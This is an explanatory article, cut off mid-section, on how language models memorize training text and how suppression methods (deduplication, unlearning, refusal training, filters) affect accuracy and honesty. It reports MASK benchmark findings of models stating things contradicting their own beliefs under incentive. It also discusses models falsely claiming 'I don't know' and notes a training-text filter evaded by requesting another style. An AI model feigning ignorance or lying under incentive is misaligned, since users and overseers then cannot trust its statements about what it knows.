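# How suppressing memorization affects the accuracy and honesty of language models

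## How language models memorize and how developers suppress it

A large language model is a neural network that developers train to predict text. It stores what it learns in its weights, billions of numbers that training adjusts. The model also memorizes part of its training text, and some models can continue a famous novel for pages in the author's own words. To reduce memorization, developers delete repeated documents from the training data, change the training procedure, alter the finished model or block some of its answers. These are all forms of suppression, which here means any method meant to keep a model from learning, retaining or stating particular training material. A model that loses part of what it learned this way may get unrelated facts wrong or make up answers, and a model trained to withhold something may deny knowing it.

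### Passages and facts

Training works on tokens, pieces of text about the length of a short word. At each position in a document, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the training program adjusts the weights to raise the probability of the actual next token. Training minimizes the loss, which is the negative logarithm of that probability, averaged over all positions. This procedure does not distinguish facts from phrasing. If a biography contains a birth date, the model lowers its loss by learning the date and by learning that this biographer writes "came into this world" for "was born".

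Verbatim memorization is a model's ability to reproduce a passage of its training text word for word, or nearly so. The usual test splits a passage in two, gives the model the first part and checks whether it produces the second. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, used 50 tokens for each part and calculated the probability of the exact continuation, which is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

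p = p₁ × p₂ × … × p₅₀

Even if the model gives every token a 90% chance, p is only about 0.5%. Cooper and colleagues counted a passage as memorized if p was at least 0.1%, which requires an average of about 87% per token. Models are normally far less certain about unfamiliar prose. Most of the 14 models tested had not memorized most of the 200 books, but Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorized almost all of *1984* and the first Harry Potter novel. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) describes one run that recovered 95.8% of a book, nearly word for word, from a commercial assistant, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, although most attempts on books still in copyright yielded 10% or less.

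The survey *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (Xiong, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports that larger models memorize more and that longer prompts extract more memorized text. Memorization also rises more than proportionally with the number of times a passage is repeated in the training data, so models seldom memorize passages that occur only a few times.

In factual recall, by contrast, the model outputs a fact from its training that the prompt does not contain. Most models can give Abraham Lincoln's birth date even if they cannot recite any of the pages that included it.

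A model can memorize a text and still fail to answer most questions about the facts in it, as Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) showed in *Physics of Language Models*. They invented 100,000 people, wrote a six-sentence biography of each (birth date, birth city, university, major, employer, place of work) and trained small models on nothing else. They then fine-tuned the models (trained them a little further) on questions and answers about half of the people and tested them on the other half. Models trained on one biography per person had learned the biographies almost perfectly but answered only 9.7% of the test questions correctly. Models trained on five biographies per person, each worded differently and with the sentences shuffled, answered 96.6% correctly.

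To find the reason, Allen-Zhu and Li then used simple classifiers to predict people's attributes from the models' internal states. In models trained on one biography per person, the classifiers could barely identify the employer (2% accuracy) until the word just before it. These models had in effect learned that whoever has this birthday, this home town and this degree works at that company. A question supplies only the name, so the models lacked the other details they needed to recall the employer. In models trained on five shuffled biographies per person, the classifiers could identify nearly every attribute as soon as the name appeared. The experiment used small models and artificial text, and famous people get varied coverage on the web, so the failure probably matters most for people whom only one or two pages mention. Even for them, the failure is less severe than it seems, because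 varied biographies of some people also helped the models answer questions about others who had only one.

Evidence for the opposite case, in which a model learns facts without being able to recite the text, is a little weaker. In *FictionalQA*, Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues (2025) mixed documents about invented events into ordinary web text and continued training existing models on the mixture. Scores on multiple-choice questions about the events rose well before the strongest models could complete all the documents word for word. Structured lists of the same facts, which the models memorized fastest, helped least with the questions. However, scores also rose on questions about events that the researchers had left out of training, so part of the gain came from learning the style of the invented material. *Guess or Recall?* (2025) offers a reason why the two abilities should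 differ: recall of a whole paragraph depends on many cues that are spread through the text and hard to separate from general language ability, and it has no single location in the model.

The difference matters in practice because a check for copied wording can miss leaked personal information. In *Undesirable Memorization in Large Language Models*, Satvaty, Verberne and Turkmen (2024) imagine a training sentence that gives John Smith's phone number. If a model later writes a new sentence about calling him and includes the correct number, it exposes his number without copying the original sentence.

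A model can also store a fact without being able to recall it directly. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David et al., 2026) counted a fact as stored if the model could supply it in its original setting, for instance when given a Wikipedia passage cut off just before the answer. It counted the fact as known only if the model also answered four differently phrased questions about it. OpenAI's GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 3 stored 95–98% of the 2,150 facts tested, but without reasoning first, they could not recall 25–33% of them. A passage of context makes guessing easier, which may inflate the storage figure somewhat, although the researchers picked facts that were hard to guess. Letting models reason before answering recovered 40–65% of the facts they had stored but could not recall directly.

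Whether a model answers correctly can also depend on which name the question uses. *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (Nishida, Shikoda and colleagues, 2026) found that the older open model Pythia-12B correctly gave David Guetta's occupation as DJ but called him an actor when the question used his pseudonym, Jack Back. In a preliminary test, changing only the name turned a right answer into a wrong one, or the reverse, in 23.7% of question pairs. One wrong answer is therefore poor evidence that a model lacks a fact.

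### Why developers suppress what models memorize

Privacy was the first motive for removing data from trained models. Article 17 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to have companies erase their personal data. Machine-learning researchers often take this to cover trained models as well as datasets, though Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) stress in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* that this reading is still disputed. Deleting a whole model because one person asks would also discard what it learned from everyone else's data, so researchers became interested in removing only that person's data.

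The second concern is copyright. If the weights contain a near-complete copy of a novel, the model might count as an infringing copy, and Cooper and colleagues note that American courts could order its destruction. Courts have so far disagreed about whether memorization inside a model is a form of copying. In 2026 a Munich court treated it as one when ruling against the music generator Suno, which contradicted an earlier British ruling in a case about images, as The Freelance reported in *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026).

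The third motive is to keep models from sharing dangerous knowledge, such as how to make biological weapons. A company that keeps its model on its own servers can monitor questions and block answers. Once it publishes the weights, anyone can modify the model and remove these protections. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) therefore explores keeping the knowledge out of the model from the start.

These motives require suppressing different things. Copyright mostly concerns wording, while privacy concerns facts that link a person to a number, a date or an illness, however they are worded. Dangerous knowledge is the hardest to define, because someone has to decide what counts as dangerous. In *Position*, a paper on the meaning of "unlearning", Yoon, Jun and No (2026) ask whether a ban on bomb-making help should cover only step-by-step instructions or also much of ordinary chemistry.

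### The methods, from training data to finished product

Developers can intervene earliest in the training data. Deduplication deletes repeated documents or passages so that the model sees each one fewer times. It targets wording, and because one copy normally remains, the facts remain too. Satvaty and colleagues cite a study of common training sets in which up to 13.6% of the material was near-duplicate. Studies have found that models recite much less training text after deduplication.

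Redaction and filtering are meant to keep a model from learning certain facts. Redaction removes or replaces particular strings, such as names and phone numbers, and leaves the rest of the document. Filtering drops entire documents on an unwanted subject. *Deep Ignorance* automatically filtered out text related to biological threats, using less than 1% of the training computation.

Other methods change the training procedure. Token masking, best known in a version called the "goldfish loss", leaves some tokens out of the loss. The model still receives these tokens as context but is never trained to predict them, so it doesn't learn some of the predictions it would need to recite the passage. Masking is meant to keep the model from learning exact wording, but the model should still learn a fact that appears in many documents, because the mask falls in different places in each one. The developers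 of the openly released Apertus models trained them this way, and *Apertus* (2025) reports no sign of recitation even for texts that the models had been trained on up to 128 times.

Differential privacy puts a mathematical limit on how much any one training example can change the model. Developers enforce it by adding random noise during training, and a number called epsilon sets the limit, with smaller values being stricter. The limit applies to both wording and facts. The model is more likely to retain common knowledge, which many examples support, than something only one document mentions.

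Unlearning aims to make a trained model behave as if it had not learned chosen material (the forget set) while keeping its knowledge of other material (the retain set). In principle, it can target wording or facts. The standard of success is a reference model that developers retrain from scratch without the forget set. Retraining a large model for every request costs far too much, so researchers look for shortcuts. This is difficult because, as Bogen and colleagues explain, nobody can find one document in the weights and delete it, as they could in a database.

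Researchers disagree about how much these shortcuts remove. *SoK*, a review of unlearning by Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025), separates methods that try to erase knowledge from methods that leave it in place and change only the model's behavior. It discusses evidence that many methods meant to erase knowledge may also change only behavior. Yoon and colleagues would reserve the word "unlearning" for methods that aim to match the retrained model. That usage is more precise, but much of the literature applies the word to anything that makes a model stop answering. Even a method that matched the retrained model perfectly might not remove a fact, because the retrained model may have learned it from other documents.

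Refusal training also acts on the finished model, but it aims to change the model's answers. Developers fine-tune the model on questions about the target, paired with either a refusal or "I don't know". The choice matters a great deal for honesty, because if the model still holds the fact, "I can't share that" is true but "I don't know" is false.

Output filters block certain answers before they reach the user, such as those containing a forbidden name or a long run of words from the training data, without changing the model's weights. Depending on what they check for, filters can suppress particular answers or particular wording, and checks on wording are easy to get around. Satvaty and colleagues describe a filter that blocked exact matches with training text but failed when users asked for the text in a different style.

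### Accuracy, honesty and the words "I don't know"

A model's statement is accurate if it is true, and honest if it matches what the model has learned. A model that learned a wrong birth date from a website and repeats it is honest but inaccurate.

In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) measured accuracy and honesty separately. They asked a model neutral questions and took its consistent answer as its belief. Then they gave it a task with an incentive to say something else, such as writing a press statement. They scored accuracy by whether the belief matched the truth, and honesty by whether the statement matched the belief. Across 27 models, those trained with more computation were more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) and, if anything, less honest (−0.60). The models are from early 2025 or before, so the scores are weak evidence about current ones. The results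 do show that a method could damage honesty without changing accuracy.

Suppose a user asks a model when Ilse Varnholt was born. She is an invented private person, a retired piano teacher whose date of birth is given as 4 March 1951 in one local newspaper article. How to interpret the model's reply depends on whether it has memorized the date.

| What the model says | It holds the date | It does not hold the date |
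|---|---|---|
| "4 March 1951." | Correct answer, and honest | Lucky guess in the form of knowledge |
| "I don't give out private people's birth dates." | Open refusal, honest | Open refusal, honest if it does not suggest that the model has the date |
| "I don't know." | False ignorance | Honest ignorance |
| "12 June 1948." | Fabrication that contradicts what the model holds | Fabrication that fills a gap |
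| "There is no such person." | False denial that contradicts what the model holds | False denial that treats missing information as proof |

Most of these replies are claims about Varnholt that anyone with the newspaper can check, but "I don't know" is a claim about the model. Suppose developers train one copy of an assistant without the article and another with it, then fine-tune the second to answer "I don't know" to questions about Varnholt. Both copies give the same answer, but it is true only for the first. Checking whether the answer is true requires evidence about what information the model has stored, which the newspaper can't provide.

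A model can falsely claim ignorance without intending to deceive. Calderon and colleagues found facts that models had stored but could not recall directly. A model would be claiming false ignorance if it said it didn't know one of these facts when it could have answered after some reasoning. Not every honesty test would catch this. Ren and colleagues do not count evasive answers as lies, and a plain "I don't know" would probably count as evasive.

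Tests of suppression can be even less informative. Yoon and colleagues point out that many measure only how rarely the model gives the reference answer. By that measure, every row of the table except the first is a success, and an open refusal scores no better than an invented birthday. Comparing the model with a reference model retrained without the article is more informative, but a bad answer can still pass. A model that never saw the article might also make up a date for Varnholt, so a fabrication after unlearning does not by itself show that unlearning caused it.

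## Theory: why suppressing memorization could produce false statements

A model that never saw Ilse Varnholt's birth date could decline to give one, but it may make one up instead. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) gives a statistical explanation. It proves that, under certain assumptions, a model that predicts text well must generate falsehoods at a rate that depends on how many facts appear only once in its training data. Researchers call plausible falsehoods from language models hallucinations, and fabrications are one kind. The result is weaker evidence against deduplication than it seems, even though deduplication leaves fewer repeats in the data. There are other reasons, though, to think that suppressing memorization has drawbacks.

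### The monofact bound

Kalai and Vempala consider arbitrary facts, meaning ones that nobody could work out from other facts. Their example is that Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich at a certain restaurant last Tuesday. Arithmetic is different, because a model can learn the rules and correctly state a sum it has never seen. The theorem also assumes ideal conditions: the training documents are independent random samples from one unchanging source, each document states at most one fact, and every stated fact is true. The model then generates statements without a prompt.

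The bound depends on two quantities. The monofact rate is the number of facts that appear exactly once in the training data, divided by the total number of training statements (not by the number of different facts). The other quantity is miscalibration. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days for which the forecast was 30%. For a language model, Kalai and Vempala group together all the statements that the model generates with the same probability. The model is calibrated if each group makes up the same share of the model's output as of real text from the source. Miscalibration is the share of probability that would have to move between groups to make them match. With at least 99% probability over the choice of training data,

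hallucination rate ≥ monofact rate − miscalibration − 300 × (facts ÷ possible falsehoods) − 7/√n

where n is the number of training statements. The last two terms are small if the data are plentiful and there are vastly more plausible falsehoods than facts. What remains is the approximate version that people usually quote, in which the hallucination rate is at least the monofact rate minus miscalibration.

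Suppose a training set contains 1,000 randomly sampled statements. Of these, 200 each give a fact that appears only once in the set, and the other 800 cover 200 other facts, with four statements for each. The monofact rate is 200/1,000, or 0.2. The argument linking this rate to a hallucination rate has three steps.

The first uses an estimate that I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing. If we set aside each of the 1,000 statements in turn, its fact will be missing from the other 999 in exactly 200 cases, because 200 of the facts appear only once. The samples are random and independent, so a statement set aside is statistically like a new one. The next statement from the same source therefore has about a 20% chance of containing a fact that the training set lacks. Statisticians call this chance the missing mass.

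Next comes calibration. If about 20% of real text states facts outside the training set, a calibrated model must also devote about 20% of its output to statements outside the training set. A model that devoted only 5% to them would be miscalibrated by about 15 percentage points. (A group can mix seen and unseen statements, which blurs this a little, but the seen ones are too few to matter much.)

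Finally, the model cannot distinguish true unseen statements from false ones. Kalai and Vempala assume that, given the training data, every unseen statement is equally likely to be a fact. Since false statements far outnumber true ones, nearly all of the 20% will be false.

With 1,000 statements, the correction 7/√n is about 0.22, which makes the bound uninformative, so the example only illustrates the arithmetic. With a million statements in the same proportions, the correction falls to 0.007.

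Ordinary training tends to make models calibrated in this sense, even though developers don't aim for it. If a group of statements has a smaller share of the model's output than of the training data, raising the whole group's probability lowers the loss, so training should keep adjusting until the shares match. OpenAI's GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining, the first stage of training, and less so after the later stages that turned it into an assistant. This is only indirect support, because the theorem concerns whole statements rather than multiple-choice answers.

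The bound applies separately to each kind of fact, and for some kinds it implies very little. Kalai and Vempala guess that half of all posts about who ate what might state a fact found only once, in which case a calibrated model would invent about half of its statements of this kind. But article titles usually appear in several places, because researchers advertise their work, so the bound doesn't explain why models have often invented references. Kalai and Vempala suspect other causes, such as too little capacity to store every title.

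### What happens when repeats are merged

Now suppose a developer deduplicates the 1,000 statements by merging each set of four duplicates into one. This leaves 400 statements, each stating a different fact. The monofact rate, calculated the same way, rises from 0.2 to 400/400, or 1. If the bound still applied, a calibrated model trained on the merged list would produce almost nothing but falsehoods.

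The bound no longer applies, because the merged list is not a random sample. The developer deleted every repeat, so if we set one statement aside, its fact will always be missing from the rest, whatever the source is like. The calculation would give 1 even if those 400 facts were the only ones in existence. The missing mass has not changed, because the merged list contains the same 400 facts as before. A new statement from the source still has about a 20% chance of containing a fact that is not on the list.

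To show that their bound could not be much higher, Kalai and Vempala describe an artificial model that ignores how often each fact appeared. It gives all known facts the same probability and spreads the rest over unseen statements. In the example, each of the 400 known facts would get 0.2% of the output, for a total of 80%, and unseen statements would share the remaining 20%. This model is nearly calibrated to the original source and hallucinates at most 20% of the time. It can be built from just the merged list and the 20% figure. Merging therefore doesn't force a model to hallucinate more, although it does destroy the information needed to calculate that figure.

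That loss could matter in practice. In a single pass through the merged list, every statement contains a fact the model has not yet been trained on, so training rewards the model for assigning probability to unfamiliar facts. If this effect were too strong, the model would generate too many new statements, most of them false. Repetition also helps models learn, so a model may retain a fact less reliably after seeing it once than after seeing it four times. Both are reasonable grounds for concern about deduplication, but neither follows from the monofact bound or indicates how large the effect would be.

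The example also exaggerates what deduplication removes. Deduplication removes repeated wording, so it would keep four newspaper reports that give the same birth date in different words. Kalai and Vempala say deduplication is one reason facts might appear only once even in a corpus the size of the web, but they also warn that real training data are not independent samples. The training experiments in the next section bear on how much harm real deduplication does.

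### Experiments with repeated examples

*Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (Miao and Kearns, 2025) tested how these three quantities are related and concluded that the results challenge "universal deduplication policies". Miao and Kearns began with simple models that choose each item based only on the one before it. The training data were facts about films, each listing two actors, a title, a director, a genre and a year. They varied the monofact rate from 0 to 100% by changing how often facts repeated, and hallucination rose roughly in a straight line from about 0 to about 50%. Hallucination rose less than the monofact rate because miscalibration also increased.

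This experiment held the number of training statements fixed, so a sample with fewer repeats contained more distinct facts for the model to learn. It therefore doesn't test deduplication, which keeps the same facts and shrinks the dataset.

Miao and Kearns then kept the monofact rate fixed and increased miscalibration. They fine-tuned four small language models on invented biographies with seven attributes each, such as birth date, college and employer. In the best-known run, T5-Small trained normally for two-thirds of the time, after which a randomly chosen 5% of the biographies appeared ten times as often. The share of false statements in the model's free-form output fell by about 40%. When prompted for a particular person's details, the model was about as accurate as just before the change. But the extra repetition prevented a small improvement, since a copy trained without it went on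 to become slightly more accurate at this task.

Miao and Kearns propose that repetition makes the model overconfident about the repeated facts, so it generates them more often and produces fewer of the uncertain statements, which include most falsehoods. This fits the bound, which permits less hallucination when miscalibration is higher. The explanation also suggests that a model can make fewer false statements by repeatedly bringing up the same few people, without knowing anything more about anyone else. Miao and Kearns warn that models could become biased toward the repeated facts.

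The 40% figure also depends heavily on the model. Late repetition helped both T5 models but made both GPT-2 models hallucinate more. The GPT-2 models, which are closer in design to today's assistants, improved only when the repetition came early, by 8–10%. Repeating examples both early and late helped none of the four. All of these models are tiny by current standards, and the biographies followed fixed templates. The experiments are decent evidence that deliberate repetition can reduce hallucination in some small models, but Miao and Kearns never compared a corpus before and after deduplication, so the results don't show that removing accidental duplicates from a web-sized corpus increases hallucination.

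### Rare cases and accuracy

Another argument is about accuracy and does not depend on calibration. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, asked why the best image classifiers fit nearly all of their training examples, including odd and mislabeled ones. Feldman showed that this fitting, which older theory treated as a fault to correct, can be necessary for the best accuracy if the data have a long tail. Long-tailed data contain many kinds of cases that are each rare but together make up a substantial share.

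Suppose a bird classifier's training set contains thousands of photographs of pigeons but only one of some unusual species, taken from an unusual angle. Memorizing that photograph is worthwhile if similar ones will turn up at a rate of about one per training set, but gains nothing if none will ever appear again. With only one example, the learning algorithm can't tell which is the case. Skipping all one-off examples would mean losing the useful ones, so the best strategy is to memorize them all.

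Feldman's definition of memorization is different from reciting text. An example's label is memorized to the extent that including the example in training raises the chance that the model labels it correctly:

memorization = P(correct label | trained with the example) − P(correct label | trained without it)

A value near 1 means that the model could not have inferred the label from the rest of the data. The central theorem then gives the price of failing to fit such examples:

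expected error ≥ best possible error + τ × (expected number of one-off examples the model gets wrong)

Here τ is the average frequency, in future data, of a kind of case that appeared exactly once in training. Feldman gives an example with 50,000 training examples and 50,000 kinds of cases that follow Zipf's distribution, a standard long-tailed distribution in which the tenth most common item is a tenth as common as the first. About 17% of the training examples are the only one of their kind, and each of these that the model fails to fit lowers its accuracy by about 0.47/50,000. In a task with ten classes, the best possible error is about 15%, and a model that fits none of these examples has an error about 7 percentage points higher.

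The argument applies most directly to differential privacy, which limits each example's influence and so rules out memorization in Feldman's sense when epsilon is around 1. Feldman cites earlier experiments in which private training cut accuracy from 92.8% to 82.7% on photographs of house numbers, but only from 99.2% to 98% on handwritten digits. For text, *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) also found lower factual scores under stricter privacy, as a later section describes. The theory also predicts that most of the losses will be on rare groups, a pattern that an average score can hide.

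The argument's implications for methods that target wording are less clear. Feldman's theorem is about labels, and the closest equivalent in a language model is recall of a rarely mentioned fact. The theorem does not require a model to recite the newspaper article about Varnholt, so a method that stopped the recitation but left the birth date would avoid the loss of accuracy. A method that also removed the date would make the model wrong about Varnholt but not about anyone else, since one person's birthday does not help predict another's. Losing an example would do wider damage only if it carried information about similar cases, as the bird photograph does. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) argues that this can happen when a model has to combine rare features that it learned separately.

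It is uncertain whether real data match these assumptions. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) cautions that it is unclear how well such results carry over to typical datasets. The direction of the effect seems more certain than its size, since the 7-point figure comes from one chosen distribution.

### Abstaining

The main reply to the monofact bound is that a model does not have to make a claim. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extended the theorem to models that receive questions and may answer "I don't know". They did so by comparing generation with a simpler task, which is to judge whether a given statement is valid. Any language model can do this task if one counts a statement as "valid" whenever the model gives it more than a certain probability. Half of the test statements are true ones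 from the source and half are random errors. Kalai and colleagues proved that

error rate ≥ 2 × (misclassification rate) − (valid answers ÷ possible errors) − miscalibration

where the ratio compares the most valid answers any question has with the fewest possible errors. If a model can't distinguish true birthdays from false ones, it will also generate false ones.

For facts with no pattern, this again gives a lower bound close to the monofact rate, now counted over questions. It is also more useful for birthdays than the 2023 bound. Each person has one right birthday and 364 wrong ones, so the 2023 bound subtracts 300 × (facts ÷ possible falsehoods), or about 0.82, which leaves almost nothing of the monofact rate. The new bound subtracts only 2/364, or about half a percentage point. If 20% of the birthday statements in a large training set concern people whose birthdays appear only once,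 a calibrated model should give false birthdays at least about 20% of the time.

This holds even if the training data contain many examples of "I don't know". A calibrated model declines about as often as its training text does and guesses the rest of the time. To get below the bound, it has to decline more often than that, which makes it miscalibrated. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a program that answers from a database and a calculator and says "I don't know" to everything else. It never hallucinates, but it would predict ordinary text poorly. The theorem therefore applies to models as they come out of pretraining, and developers can change this behavior in later training.

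A model that only reproduced documents from an error-free training set would also make no errors. Suppressing verbatim memorization prevents a model from avoiding errors this way, although nobody would want an assistant that could only recite documents.

Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, showed that miscalibration alone does not prevent hallucination. They proved, in Kalai and Vempala's original setting, that a model will very probably hallucinate if it gives a substantial share of its probability to statements outside its training data, whether or not it is calibrated. To avoid this, a model must stick to statements it has seen or decline to make one. A model that declines every question makes no errors but is useless, so *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability* (2026) treats the real trade-off as one between avoiding errors and covering many questions.

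Common tests encourage models to guess. Most give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model has a 10% chance of being right, guessing earns 0.1 points on average and declining earns 0, so guessing gives a higher expected score whenever the model has any chance of being right. Of ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the other gave only partial credit. They propose stating a confidence threshold t in the question and deducting t/(1 − t) points for each error. If the model's chance of being right is c, guessing then earns c − (1 − c) × t/(1 − t) points on average, which is positive only if c is greater than t. At a threshold of 75%, an error loses three points, and a guess with a 10% chance of being right loses 2.6 points on average.

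In a follow-up, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) asked four leading models of late 2025 more than 4,000 short factual questions. They then had each model answer twice and decline if its two answers disagreed. This safeguard reduced errors in all four models but also reduced the number of correct answers. Google's Gemini 3 Pro fell from 0.71 to 0.61 on plain accuracy but rose from 0.43 to 0.52 when a point was deducted for each error. A developer who looked only at accuracy, the usual score, would therefore have rejected a safeguard that reduced errors. The experiment does not show that scoring caused the models to guess, because it did not retrain them under different scoring rules.

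The same incentive would affect a model that has lost facts through suppression. If developers then select or train it for accuracy, they reward it for guessing at the missing facts. Developers can reduce this risk more easily than usual, because they often know what they removed and can train the model to decline questions about it. The monofact bound therefore does not make fabrication after suppression inevitable.

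However, Kalai and colleagues count "I don't know" as a valid answer to every question, so a model that falsely claims not to know Varnholt's birth date would not be making an error under their theory.

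## Training experiments with deduplicated, redacted or filtered data

The monofact bound does not establish how much harm deduplication does in practice. Researchers can measure this directly by training one copy of a model on the original data and another on the altered data, then comparing them. They have done this with deduplicated text, text stripped of names and text stripped of a whole topic. They have measured recitation and general prediction fairly well, but have seldom checked how the models respond when asked about facts they could not learn from the altered data.

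### What deduplication removes

*Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (Lee, Ippolito and colleagues, 2021) uses two methods to remove duplicate text. One deletes passages repeated word for word across documents. Comparing every pair of documents would take too long, so the program joins the whole dataset into a single string and lists all its suffixes (the text from each position to the end) in alphabetical order. For the string "banana", the list begins "a", "ana", "anana". Suffixes that start with the same passage end up next to each other, so the program only has to compare neighbors. If two neighbors start with the same 50 or more tokens, it deletes the shared passage from one document and keeps the rest of that document.

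The other method deletes whole documents that are nearly the same as another, such as two flight advertisements that differ only in the cities and months. It splits each document into overlapping runs of five words. The overlap s between two documents is the number of runs they share, divided by the number of different runs in the two together. To avoid calculating s for every pair, the program gives each document a signature of 9,000 numbers, in 450 groups of 20, built so that any one number matches with probability s. It looks more closely at a pair only if at least one whole group matches, which has the probability

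1 − (1 − s²⁰)⁴⁵⁰

The chance that the program selects two documents for comparison is about 99.5% if they overlap by 80%, but only about 0.04% if they overlap by 50%. For each selected pair, the program counts the edits needed to turn one document into the other. It treats the two as duplicates if the number of edits is less than a fifth of the longer document's length. Finally, it links duplicates into groups and keeps one document from each.

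In C4, a large collection of web pages, about 3% of documents were near-duplicates and about 7% of tokens were in passages repeated word for word. One 61-word sentence of wedding advice appeared more than 61,000 times.

Lee and colleagues trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on the original C4 dataset and on a version from each kind of deduplication, then had each model write 100,000 texts without a prompt. After one pass through the original data, 1.926% of the model's output tokens were part of a 50-token passage copied from its training data. Removing near-duplicates cut this to 0.189%, and removing exact duplicates cut it to 0.138%.

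In *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022) gave the same models a harder test, prompting them with the beginnings of training passages. Among passages that occurred fewer than 35 times in the original data, the model trained after exact deduplication completed 1.2% word for word, compared with 3.6% for the model trained without deduplication. Deduplication did not help for passages that occurred more than about 100 times. Carlini and colleagues suspect that the deduplication programs missed some slightly altered copies. They also cite Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel (2022), who studied how often models emit a passage depending on how many times it is repeated in the training data, and concluded that deduplication reduces privacy risks.

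These early models lost little general ability. They predicted new web text about as well as models trained on the original data, except where the text had duplicates in that data, and exact deduplication made them better at predicting Wikipedia articles. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) reports that deduplication raised the loss of models with 146 million parameters, but the test text came from the original collection, including its repeats, so models that had memorized boilerplate had an advantage.

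Later work suggests that leaving repeats in the training data can waste a lot of computation. In *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models*, Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) trained models of 34 to 344 million parameters. They always took 10% of the training tokens from a pool of repeated documents and varied only the pool's size, from a large pool repeated a few times to a tiny one repeated thousands of times. The damage was greatest between these extremes. At the worst setting, with somewhere between 100 and 160 repeats of each document, the largest model did no better on new text than a model trained without repeats using 67% of the computation. Loss rose by only 1.0–4.2% across the experiments, but even a small rise corresponds to a lot of computation, because loss falls slowly as computation grows.

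None of these measurements tests factual knowledge specifically, because most of the tokens in a text are not names or dates. Lee and colleagues wrote that they had not investigated the harms of deduplication, and that answering questions without a reference text requires memorization.

### Why facts need repetition

Kandpal and colleagues (2023), cited by Kirchenbauer and colleagues, found that a model is better at connecting two names that occur together more often in its training data. This is a correlation, but it suggests that deleting some of the occurrences could reduce what a model knows.

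In *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) tracked how a model learned and forgot individual facts. They continued training partly trained versions of OLMo, an open model, on the usual text mixed with passages about invented subjects, such as a government of Mars. Each passage appeared ten times verbatim, ten times in different words, or only once. After every training step, the researchers measured the probability the model assigned to a key phrase in the original sentence, in a paraphrase of it, and in a new sentence that required combining several statements.

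Each exposure raised the probability within a few steps, and it then sank as training went on with other text. Chang and colleagues measured what share of the gain was left some number of steps after the last peak:

retained share = (log-probability now − log-probability before the first exposure) ÷ (log-probability at the peak − log-probability before the first exposure)

The share fell almost linearly with the logarithm of the number of steps, so it dropped about as much between steps 10 and 100 as between steps 100 and 1,000.

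If this is right, a fact has to reappear in the training data before the gain in probability from its last appearance has faded. If the gap is too long, the probability never builds up, no matter how long training lasts. Chang and colleagues call the longest gap that still allows learning the learnability threshold. They extrapolated it from fitted lines rather than observing it, but it would explain why models know so little about people whom few documents mention.

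Identical copies raised the probability more than paraphrases did, even in the reworded test sentences. But the model forgot the copies faster, and by the end of the measurement the two gains were about equal. Chang and colleagues argue that paraphrases are better because their gain lasts longer, and because frequent copies strengthen the exact wording more than the fact, which makes the model more likely to recite.

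The evidence that models forget paraphrased facts more slowly than copied ones is fairly weak. For reworded sentences, the rate of loss early in training was 0.24 with copies and 0.20 with paraphrases, but late in training it was 0.21 with both. For sentences that combined several statements, the late version of the model forgot paraphrased facts slightly faster (0.19) than copied ones (0.16).

Other experiments with invented facts give stronger evidence that variety helps models learn. Allen-Zhu and Li's models could hardly answer questions about people after training on one biography of each person, but answered nearly all of them after training on five differently worded biographies of each. Kirchenbauer and colleagues' models learned facts about invented events when 5% of the training samples were fiction. When they raised the share to 50% or 100%, which repeated the same documents much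 more often, the models appeared to memorize the wording without any visible period of learning to generalize.

### Copies of a document and independent statements of a fact

Most of the apparent conflict is resolved by the fact that deduplication removes copies of the same text but keeps different texts that state the same fact. If twelve newspapers each write their own report on Ilse Varnholt's retirement and include her birth date, deduplication keeps all twelve reports, and the training data still contains the date twelve times. Deduplication should not harm the model's recall of a fact like this, and it may help a little by reducing the training time spent on boilerplate.

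If twelve newspapers print the same agency report, deduplication leaves one copy, so the model sees the date once instead of twelve times. Lee and colleagues found many such articles in news data, identical except for the formatting. If gains accumulate as Chang and colleagues describe, the model should learn the date less well. The comparison between copies and paraphrases does not remove this concern, because deduplication does not turn copies into paraphrases. That helps if the aim is to protect Varnholt, but deduplication would also weaken the model's recall of a small town's election result that reached the web through a single agency report.

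Near-duplicate removal can also delete facts. Much of what it caught in C4 and Wikipedia was computer-generated text, identical except for names, places, products and dates. If a school directory had one page per teacher, each with the same sixty words around a different name and birth date, the program would treat the pages as duplicates and keep only one, deleting the other teachers' names and birth dates. Lee and colleagues did not analyze the deleted text for lost facts, so their results don't show how often this happens. They also note that attributions often repeat across documents. If exact deduplication deletes the attribution and leaves the content, a model could learn a claim without learning who made it.

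A decisive experiment would train one model on deduplicated data and another on the original data, then test both on facts grouped by how many independent documents state them, counting false answers separately from "I don't know". None of the experiments above did this. Deduplication seems to pose little risk for widely reported facts, but it probably poses a risk of unknown size for facts with a single source.

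### Redacting names and personal details

Deduplication leaves at least one copy of most personal details, so a developer who wants them gone has to redact them. Training sets are too large to redact by hand, so developers usually use a named-entity recognizer, a model trained on labeled text to mark words that refer to people, organizations, places, dates and so on. A program then replaces the marked words with a placeholder.

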